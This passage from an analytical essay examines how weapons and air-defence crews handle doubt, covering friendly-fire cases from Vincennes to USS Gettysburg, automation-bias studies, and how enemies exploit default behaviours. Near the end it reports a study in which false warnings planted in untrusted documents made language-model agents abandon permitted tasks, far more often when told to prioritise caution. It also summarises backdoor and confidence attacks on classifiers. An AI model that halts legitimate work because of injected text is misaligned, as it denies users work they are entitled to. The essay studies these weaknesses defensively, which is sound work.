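In the Tornado case, the missing communications link is the most promising trigger for a default response, because the crew knew about it well before they had to decide. The battery was there to protect troops from missiles, so the default shouldn't have stopped all firing. A narrower one could have kept the ballistic missile defence running but required the crew to call through the neighbouring battery before firing in self-defence. That might have worked if they had a minute to spare. If they had only ten seconds, they could perhaps have switched off the radar, so that an anti-radiation missile would have had no signal to follow. But some of these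 missiles can continue to the radar's last known position, and the battery can't detect other threats while its radar is off.

A missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF mode, "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. If one friendly flight in 20 had failed to reply, there would have been about 2,050 such flights over the campaign, or 228 for each ballistic missile Patriot engaged. A missing reply should therefore prompt another check and count for little in the decision to fire. It shouldn't be a reason to abort, because missiles never reply and the battery would never fire at one.

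Missing codes, by contrast, indicate a fault in the battery's own identification check. Software can test for them before any track appears and warn the crew that a lack of reply in that mode doesn't show whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.

An implausible track is harder to define. The Ministry of Defence said the Tornado was following the published speed and height for a return to its base, but Government Executive reported that it had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft, so a check against safe corridors might not have caught the error. Watching the track for longer seems better, because a missile homing on the radar has to keep flying toward it, while a landing aircraft does not. For a supposed ballistic missile, two batteries could compare the launch points implied by their tracks. A large difference would suggest a false track, although interference might sometimes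 produce false tracks that agree.

Several of these triggers would have applied to the Tornado, but none would clearly have applied to the F/A-18 without better data links. White's best protection would probably have been a shared air picture showing his aircraft close to the supposed missile. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the ability to match tracks between systems were "simply not there".

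Much of the remedy comes before a track appears on the radar. In a 2018 study of American operations, the research organisation CNA recommended making critical decisions earlier so that operators have fewer to make under pressure. One such decision would have been to tighten the Patriot's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile so that they fit Iraq's weapons.

### What the reviews recommended and what changed

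The British inquiry led to changes meant to reveal failures of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system that a crew would otherwise not notice. The head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and for the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations.

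A 2003 US Army lessons-learned briefing recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding batteries that operate alone. It also favoured procedural identification, such as safe areas for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe return corridors, a better air picture and more operator control over the system's main actions. By December 2004 the Army had reported adding satellite radio at battalion level and improving the software that classifies objects and matches tracks.

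The Air Force made the most drastic change. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. A battery that got no answer could not fire. Hawley notes that many ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for controllers to approve a shot in time. No more ballistic missiles came during that campaign, so the rule was never tested. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

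Hawley's two accounts suggest that the Army's fixes were incomplete. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, there were still too many mistaken shots at friendly aircraft and too many of the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost connections. The crews' poor training also made it hard to judge how much the new software helped. By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but it had not substantially lengthened their training. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced situations they hadn't practised.

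A comparable failure occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Investigators found that key systems had been failing for weeks beforehand, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A record of such faults could trigger a stricter default, however the computer labels the next track.

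## Whether a person can settle the doubt in time

Holding fire to ask a person is useful only if the answer is better than what the weapon would have done alone. The threshold rule gives a rough minimum for the operator's accuracy. The munition's confidence is 0.55, and its threshold of 0.8 implies that a mistaken engagement is four times as bad as a missed one. If a missed engagement counts as a loss of 1, aborting has an expected loss of 0.55. Asking an operator and obeying has an expected loss of 2.35 times the operator's error rate, where 2.35 is the sum of 0.55 for launchers wrongly spared and 4 × 0.45 for other trucks wrongly hit. Asking is therefore better than aborting only if the operator is right more than about 77% of the time, even when waiting does no harm.

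Patriot crews made two fatal errors in 2003, mostly because they accepted the computer's label. Crews elsewhere have made different kinds of mistakes.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship's Aegis radar and missile system had recorded the airliner's path second by second, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the recording with the crew's accounts.

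| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet, where the missile hit | A descent, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only a code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | A code in Mode II, a military mode, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off the centre line | Off the usual line and turning to attack |

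The military code probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the device that reads transponder codes didn't follow the track automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept picking up signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, where the airport was also a military airfield. The air was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have supplied the code. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and the label spread through the control room.

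The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because they came mainly from one petty officer whose own screen would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he expects. The inquiry also allowed that the petty officer may simply have called out the shrinking distance to the aircraft, which others heard as its height, or may have mixed up the two figures on his screen. The remembered 7,800 feet was the airliner's real height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

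The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. His large displays couldn't show height, so he relied on an air-warfare officer, who relied on the petty officer. The air-warfare officer could have checked the height on his own console but didn't. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

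Rogers told his commander that he intended to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but then held fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The commander approved the shot and told him to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable data link to check the identification, so he relied on the mistaken one Vincennes had sent. The ship broadcast warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening. The delay brought Rogers no good information, and it left time for the false reports that the aircraft was descending.

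The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from the ship's own computers. His superiors disagreed about how much the false height mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still attack.

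The inquiry's findings don't support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had the right height and the right code, but an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as the aircraft left the coast, and a person still had to work out what it was.

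### Flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation.

The unit had moved at 04:54 that morning, FlightGlobal reports, and the move left its radar misaligned. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) cites Iran's interim report for an error of 107 degrees, while the final report, published in March 2021, gave 105. An airliner flying away from the airport therefore looked to the operator like something heading for Tehran.

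Iran's procedure required an operator who saw a threat to report it to a coordination centre and hold fire until the centre approved. According to Iran's interim report, quoted by OPSGROUP, a network for people who work in flight operations, the unit tried to report the target but couldn't get through. The operator broke the procedure by firing "without receiving any response from the Coordination Centre".

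So the second default, the one for when nobody answers, was already in place, and it was the right one. But it existed only as an instruction to the operator, who was still able to fire without permission. A launcher that needed a release code from the centre would have enforced it, though a unit cut off from its commanders then couldn't have shot at a real missile either. Iran had already accepted that limitation in its written procedure, but the operator fired anyway, perhaps believing that an attack was seconds away.

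A working link would probably have helped, because the military's coordination centre had cleared the flight to leave. But it might not have been enough. If the operator had reported the target's position from the misaligned radar, an aircraft 10 kilometres away would have seemed to be about 16 kilometres from its true position. The centre might then have found no airliner due there and become more suspicious. An operator should therefore also report anything that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. Flight 752's transponder was working normally, and its code could have identified the aircraft wherever it appeared on the radar.

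The best time to find the fault was before Flight 752 took off. Four other flights left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the unit had moved. The Government of Canada's forensic analysis, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, argues that earlier departures would probably also have appeared to come from the wrong direction and that the unit's immediate command should have noticed, and it calls Iran's explanation incomplete. The unit had about 80 minutes between moving and firing, and comparing the radar picture with one known departure would have taken a few minutes.

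### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second jet's crew switched on their afterburners, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

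The Truman's group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones that night, launched by the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. People aboard Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, Marine Corps Times reports, and somebody had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

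The crew had little chance to correct this with the ship's equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several faults that the Navy's investigation found. The IFF system sometimes showed stale replies, failed to display the newest military mode or didn't match replies to tracks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble.

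The people on watch didn't know that their IFF was faulty, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the jets, when it was partly due to a fault on their own ship. The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

The investigators also found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Business Insider reports that they named fatigue as a possible factor. The Navy redacted much of the published report, so it is hard to judge how much weight fatigue deserves.

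Even so, the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people across the carrier group had the information and time to prevent it. The group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for a subordinate or colleague challenging a bad decision firmly enough to stop it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the crew failed to voice concerns and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. One reason may be that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

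The second shot is more worrying than the first because there was new evidence by then. The first jet had been hit about a minute earlier, and the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had called a missile. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, and people aboard the cruiser ignored or didn't hear the calls from others. A crew that has just fired should have to check again before the next launch, at least when the next target isn't about to hit anything, because the first missile's result is evidence the captain didn't have when giving the first order.

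The crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct altitude reading on their screens, while the crew of the Gettysburg trusted a broken identification system. A rule of always deferring to the machine would have helped the airliner that the Vincennes fired on but not the jets that the Gettysburg fired on, and a rule of always deferring to the crew would have helped in neither case.

### Following the machine's advice

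Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few studies of it among soldiers, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They had 10 seconds, or 7 in some rounds, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

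The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. All were 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

This is only modestly encouraging for people who favour asking. The surveys were three years apart, and many people learned more about AI in between. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets' score happens to be about the pass mark in the munition example. They were beginners, and trained identifiers should do better. But identifiers in a war would also be tired and frightened, and a 12-minute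 survey taken for a little course credit can't reproduce those conditions.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading, though a true rate that high would be a serious problem for any system that depends on people accepting good advice. The paper says it counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice, or roughly 524. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included nearly every easier round with advice, and many of the supposed rejections may be people keeping an answer that already agreed with the advice.

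Having people answer before they saw the advice may itself have made them less likely to defer to it, since changing an answer takes more effort than accepting one. A weapon's designers could easily copy this. When the munition flags a truck for review, the screen could show the picture first, record the operator's judgement, and then reveal that the software has classified the truck as a launcher. The two judgements would also be more independent.

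### Missing what the machine doesn't flag

The West Point study couldn't test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, but an older experiment did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had never had it and had to watch the gauges themselves.

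If a weapon holds fire only when its confidence drops, its operator will learn to look when it sends an alert. If the software identifies a milk tanker as a launcher with high confidence, it won't send one, and an operator who has come to depend on alerts may not be looking. A more accurate machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

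Attention also fades when little happens. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he found that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

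An operator will rarely miss a weapon's question, because it can flash and beep, unlike Mackworth's faint, silent signals. But an operator who has watched quiet screens for two hours may not know where the friendly units are or what the truck was doing a minute ago, and will spend the first seconds of a short hold finding out. A force that relies on holds should keep watches short and have the system send a brief summary with each question.

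### Showing people how sure the machine is

An operator could use the machine's advice more sensibly if the screen showed how reliable that advice was. The West Point experiment tested a simple version of this by describing some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. For the public, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets took the label into account, but it couldn't have made them more accurate, because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of the label.

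In real use, a label can carry information. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested people in a simulated infantry task with an aid that could recognise friendly soldiers but labelled everyone else "unknown". Like a missing IFF reply, "unknown" could mean an enemy or a friend whose equipment had failed. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the experimenters told them how reliable it was.

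A confidence score that changes with the situation can help a person more than a fixed one. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots deal with ice on a simulated aircraft, helped by a system that diagnosed where the ice was. Some pilots knew only how accurate the system was overall, while others saw its confidence rise and fall. The pilots who saw these changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that turned out to be wrong.

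These results favour showing the munition's operator the fall from 0.93 to 0.55 and when it began. But they apply only if the number reflects how likely the classifier is to be right, and a vehicle classifier can be confidently wrong about kinds of object missing from its training data. Showing the condition of the sensors may be more useful. On Gettysburg, the words "IFF unreliable" beside each unanswered query would have been more informative to the watch than a percentage, and the crew could have understood them without knowing any statistics.

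### Doubts that stopped a shot

Three disasters are weak evidence of how often people get such decisions right, because inquiries usually follow disasters. If a crew doubts a track, waits, and sees an airliner pass overhead, there is nothing to investigate. Often nobody learns what the track was, so nobody can count the decision as a success. Navies also have reasons not to disclose how close they came to firing.

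The Vincennes inquiry has dozens of pages on the seven minutes that ended in the shootdown, but only a few pieces of evidence about the missing cases, each a line or two long. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. The day before the shootdown, the cruiser USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening.

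Some people had the right answer about Flight 655. An officer on Vincennes saw that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the warning changed nothing. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some of the crew thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged that it was no threat. Two sailors said they had reported their view to the officer running the ship's control room, who didn't remember hearing it. Nobody had the job of making sure the doubt reached the person with the firing key.

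The best-known case in which a person's doubt made a difference is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars hadn't confirmed any. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and his job was reporting an attack, not firing. His story became widely known only in the 1990s, which suggests that many smaller cases may never have become public.

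Doubt may also have stopped a shot aboard the Gettysburg. The ship tracked a third friendly jet that night and didn't fire at it, but the published accounts don't explain why, and the crew may simply have learned by then what they had hit. Near misses are recorded mainly when someone fires a missile. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and that the drone survived only because of a technical fault on the ship.

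Asking can also cause harm that no one records as an air defence incident. On 8 June 1988, the frigate USS Halyburton challenged an aircraft near Dubai without making clear which one it meant. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship instructed, and nearly collided with another airliner. A force that wants to know how well its holds work would have to log events like this, along with every question, the answer, how long it took and what the target turned out to be.

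### One operator and many weapons

All these crews were dealing with a handful of tracks. An operator who supervises dozens of weapons, as in the earlier example of smoke drifting across a valley, also has to choose how long to spend on each question. The following example uses invented figures:

- One operator supervises 40 circling munitions, and 12 of them ask for help at the same moment.
- Each munition can wait 120 seconds before its second default takes over.
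- Each has a 0.55 chance of having found a launcher, so the 12 trucks include 6.6 launchers on average.
- The operator takes one question at a time and needs 5 seconds to switch between them.
- Answers get more accurate with time: 70% are right after 10 seconds of looking, 90% after 20 and 95% after 60.
- A launcher that escapes costs 1 and a strike on another truck costs 4.

| Time spent looking at each picture | Questions answered | Average cost if unanswered munitions abort | Average cost if they attack |
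|---|---|---|---|
| The operator answers none | 0 | 6.6 | 21.6 |
| 10 seconds | 8 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 5.3 | 15.3 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 6.2 | 19.9 |

At 20 seconds per picture, the operator can answer questions about four vehicles, of which about 2.2 are launchers and 1.8 are other trucks. One answer in ten is wrong, which adds a loss of 0.22 for launchers spared and 0.72 for trucks hit. The other eight munitions run out of time. If they abort, 4.4 more launchers escape, bringing the total loss to about 5.3.

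The right pace for the operator depends on the second default, which is whether unanswered munitions abort or attack. If they abort, rushing is worse than not asking at all, because a rushed operator is right only 70% of the time, below the pass mark of 77%. If they attack, rushing is the best choice, because even a poor answer is better than an unchecked strike. Operators therefore need to know which default applies before the questions arrive. In this example, changing the second default from attacking to aborting saves more at every pace than any change of pace could.

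Three operators who each took 20 seconds per picture could answer all 12 questions, which would lower the average cost to about 2.8. But that would mean keeping three rested operators ready for every 40 munitions, which is a lot for a rare burst of questions. The assumption of 90% accuracy in 20 seconds may also be optimistic, since Rogers had more than three minutes and a trained team to identify a single aircraft and still got it wrong.

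Software could reduce the operator's workload by grouping questions with a common cause. If smoke has covered all 12 trucks, the operator might need to answer only once, by ordering every munition in the valley to climb and look from the other side. But it would be dangerous to let one answer decide whether to attack all the trucks, because a single mistaken "yes" would send 12 munitions into their dives.

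## Whether an enemy can cause the doubt on purpose

Smoke that drifts across a valley by chance may prevent a few attacks. If the enemy learns that smoke makes the munitions break off, it will make smoke wherever it has a launcher to protect. A force can measure how often chance conditions cause doubt and plan for it, but it can't do the same for doubt the enemy causes, because the enemy will cause more whenever that helps it.

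### How an enemy can exploit each default

If a weapon aborts when it loses confidence, an enemy can defend against it cheaply. Suppose a munition costs $50,000 and a smoke canister $100. If each canister makes one munition ditch, the enemy spends $1 for every $500 the attacker loses. The enemy only has to lower the weapon's confidence score from 0.93 to below 0.8, without hiding the launcher completely or making it look like a tanker. An enemy who works out where the munitions ditch can also collect one and study its software.

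If a weapon responds to doubt by holding and asking its operator, an enemy who causes doubt gains time. A launcher that needs four minutes to fire and drive off may escape if the munition holds twice for two minutes. The enemy can also overload the operator. In the earlier example, an operator who spent 20 seconds on each picture could answer only four of 12 simultaneous questions, so raising doubts about a dozen worthless trucks would keep the operator busy while the real launcher moved. Russia does something similar to Ukraine's air defences by mixing cheap decoy drones, many of them unarmed, into its attacks. If the enemy can also jam the link, the munition receives no answer and falls back on its second default.

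A weapon that continues may hit whatever the enemy puts in front of it. The enemy can drive the launcher behind a barn and leave a decoy in view, or let a civilian truck come out the other side. If false navigation signals shift the munition's estimate of its position, it may attack the commander's own troops. Using civilians as a shield is illegal, but under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I the attacker must still take the usual precautions to protect those civilians.

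### Attacks on the confidence score

Most research on fooling image-recognition networks is about making them give wrong answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes only a network's confidence in its answers. Tiny changes to digital images lowered the network's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. In one example, the network ended up more confident when it mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank than when it correctly identified a real tank.

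One network stayed 77.7% accurate throughout, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. But its error rate on the images it was confident enough to act on, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, rose from about 7% to 30%. In this test the attackers could see the label the network gave each image but not its inner workings, and they used ten other networks as stand-ins to work out the changes. In a separate test, with full access to a network designed to abstain when unsure, they raised its error rate on the images it accepted from 0.12% to about 8%.

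Ensembles resisted the attack better the more networks they contained, but it still did serious damage to an ensemble of five. One practical weakness Galil and El-Yaniv name is that the attacker has to know the right answer for each image. That would rarely be a problem for an enemy army, because it knows which of its trucks are launchers.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies several versions of this attack, including one that only lowers confidence and one that only raises it, again without changing the labels. Lowering confidence could make a munition abort, and raising it could keep the abort routine from starting. These attacks were also digital, which limits what they show about weapons. An enemy on the ground can't edit individual pixels in the munition's images unless it has broken into the munition's computer. Without that access, it has to use paint, netting, smoke or printed patterns,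 which must work from many angles and in changing light.

Physical tests show smaller but still useful effects. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) tested printed frames around car number plates against a plate reader. The frame designed to disrupt detection lowered mean confidence by 17.8%, with a smaller drop on a larger detector (14.2%) than on a small one (20.5%). Reading number plates is a different task from recognising launchers, but a fall of 17.8% would take the munition's score from 0.93 to about 0.76, which is enough to trigger an abort at 0.8.

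A high confidence threshold makes it easier for an enemy to cause doubt. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured how often an attack succeeded at different thresholds, using images that each showed one person. For one common detector, the success rate rose from 67% at a threshold of 0.1 to 84% at 0.7. For another, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81% at 0.4. This is partly arithmetic, since a score doesn't have to fall as far to drop below a higher threshold. A commander who raises the threshold to protect civilians should therefore expect the enemy to cause more aborts.

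Defences help somewhat. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against printed patches that drivers put on car roofs to evade an overhead camera. They trained the detector on pictures with the background blacked out and random patterns on the cars, so that it learned to rely on the car itself. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on cars without a patch. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and trials with printed patches confirmed the improvement. A gain of that size would raise a detector's confidence in identifying a launcher from 0.55 to 0.87.

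Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One had a similar public model and similar training pictures but knew nothing about the defence, while the other had the defended detector itself. A military buyer should ask for results against both, because an enemy that starts with only a public model may later get the detector by recovering a crashed munition. The main tests used a fixed camera above a street, which is an easier setting than a dive at 50 metres a second.

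### Doubt planted in training or in messages

An enemy may also tamper with the software before the weapon reaches the front. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a model's owner trains it to report low confidence on a chosen kind of input while still giving the right label. Its example is a lender that wants an excuse to delay loans to certain people. A dishonest supplier could do the same to a weapon, so that it hesitated over one type of launcher and worked normally otherwise.

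The attack was digital and required control over training. An audit can detect it, because the model's accuracy in the affected region is far higher than its confidence. But the auditor's test images have to include that region, so the audit will miss the attack if nobody tests the launcher in question.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a related digital attack on systems that abstain unless they can prove that small changes to the input wouldn't alter the answer. An attacker who can interfere with training could make such a system abstain whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The paper concludes that a fallback must be able to handle the whole workload, since an attacker can make the system use it every time. A force that staffs its operator desk for the two or three questions an hour it saw in training would not meet that requirement.

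An enemy can also manipulate who gets the question. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) covers systems that pass each case to one of several experts. An attacker can alter the input to steer cases to a less accurate expert, or to send one expert more than a fair share.

Language-model agents have shown the same weakness with plain text. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) adapted 51 of the paired tasks that Liu and colleagues had built to test whether agents stop when they should. Xiao planted false warnings, such as a notice that a file was on hold, in documents the agents would read. The attacker could write only to these untrusted documents and had no access to the model or to official records.

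With ordinary instructions, false warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash from completing 9.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. When Xiao told the model to put caution first, the figure rose to 86.3%. The model still completed 96% of tasks when there was no false warning, so a test without such warnings would not have revealed the problem. The figure also rose for two other models, from 22% to 65% and from 27% to 41%.

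Xiao then told the models to check each warning against trusted records before stopping, and labelled which sources were trustworthy. On a smaller set of 15 tasks, Gemini's completion rate with the false warnings rose from 13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. Forging the labels made little difference, because the models could still consult the records. These changes worked less well on publishing tasks, and Xiao ran most tasks only once.

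The result applies fairly directly to any message that can make a weapon stop, even though these agents aren't weapons. If a munition obeys every recall signal it receives, the enemy can transmit one, so the recall needs a code that proves who sent it.

### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

Jamming blocks a radio signal with noise. The receiver usually detects the loss, so the weapon loses confidence in its link or position and can start its default action. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Patt said Russian electronic warfare had cut this to 6% within six weeks, so a test report from the first month would have been badly out of date by the third.

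Spoofing is more dangerous for a default triggered by low confidence, because a receiver that accepts false signals can report a wrong position with high confidence. In June 2017, satellite receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport. A navigator can see that a ship isn't at an airport, but a munition over featureless fields may have nothing in view that contradicts the false position.

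An enemy can also use jamming and spoofing together. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's link to trigger its lost-link behaviour, which was to fly home on autopilot, and had then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

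Decoys are usually meant to keep confidence high rather than lower it. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. An attacker can also use decoys to exploit a defender's readiness to engage. On the first night of the 1991 air war against Iraq, American forces sent drones and gliding decoys towards Baghdad. Iraqi crews switched on their radars to track them, and American aircraft fired missiles at the radars.

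### When the radar goes quiet

For about sixty years, radar crews have deliberately caused doubt in anti-radiation missiles by switching off the radar that the missile is homing in on. When North Vietnamese crews did this, the American Shrike had nothing to steer by. Engineers responded with default behaviors that make switching off less useful.

| What the missile does when it loses the signal | What the enemy must now do | How it can go wrong |
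|---|---|---|
| Flies on to the radar's remembered position | Move the radar as well as switch it off | Errors in the missile's own position carry it elsewhere |
| Waits overhead for the signal to return | Keep the radar off for as long as the missile waits | The signal that returns may be a decoy's |
| Homes in on a jammer that is hiding the target | Stop jamming, or lose the jammer | The enemy may have put the jammer beside a hospital |

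A missile that remembers a radar's position can continue its attack after the radar switches off. The American HARM works this way, and a newer version also carries a small radar to look for the target near the end of its flight. If the missile is one minute away and the enemy radar takes five minutes to pack up, the crew can't save the radar just by switching it off.

Waiting overhead is a form of holding. The British ALARM missile, first used in the 1991 Gulf War, could climb high and descend slowly under a parachute while it searched for radar signals. If the radar came back on, the missile dropped the parachute and attacked. The Harpy can circle for hours while it waits for a radar signal. In both cases the radar may survive, but only by staying off, which prevents it from guiding missiles at aircraft.

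A weapon can go further and home on the jammer, steering by the signal the enemy is using to cause doubt. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, can do this.

The Kosovo war of 1999 shows the value and the limits of these defaults. NATO aircraft fired more than 700 anti-radiation missiles in 78 days, yet most of Serbia's mobile SA-6 batteries survived, largely because their crews used their radars sparingly. That caution also made the batteries much less effective, and Serbian fire brought down only two crewed NATO aircraft. One HARM fired at a radar in Yugoslavia hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, but killed nobody.

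The loitering munition can copy some of this. If it circles above the smoke for ten minutes, the enemy needs ten minutes of smoke instead of a few seconds. But smoke, unlike a radar's signal, doesn't help to identify its source, which may be someone covering a launcher or a farmer burning straw.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation and did not specify whether the missiles that hit the jets came from the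 ground or from another aircraft.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. According to TWZ, the Wall Street Journal attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18, citing three people familiar with the initial reports. If these accounts are correct, a human pilot fired, and a weapon's automatic default does not explain the losses.

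An unverified video that appears to show the engagement suggests that the aircraft were close enough to see each other, according to *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026). A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have talked the Kuwaiti pilot into seeing an enemy, but thought even that was barely plausible. It is also unclear whether the F-15Es were sending friendly IFF codes.

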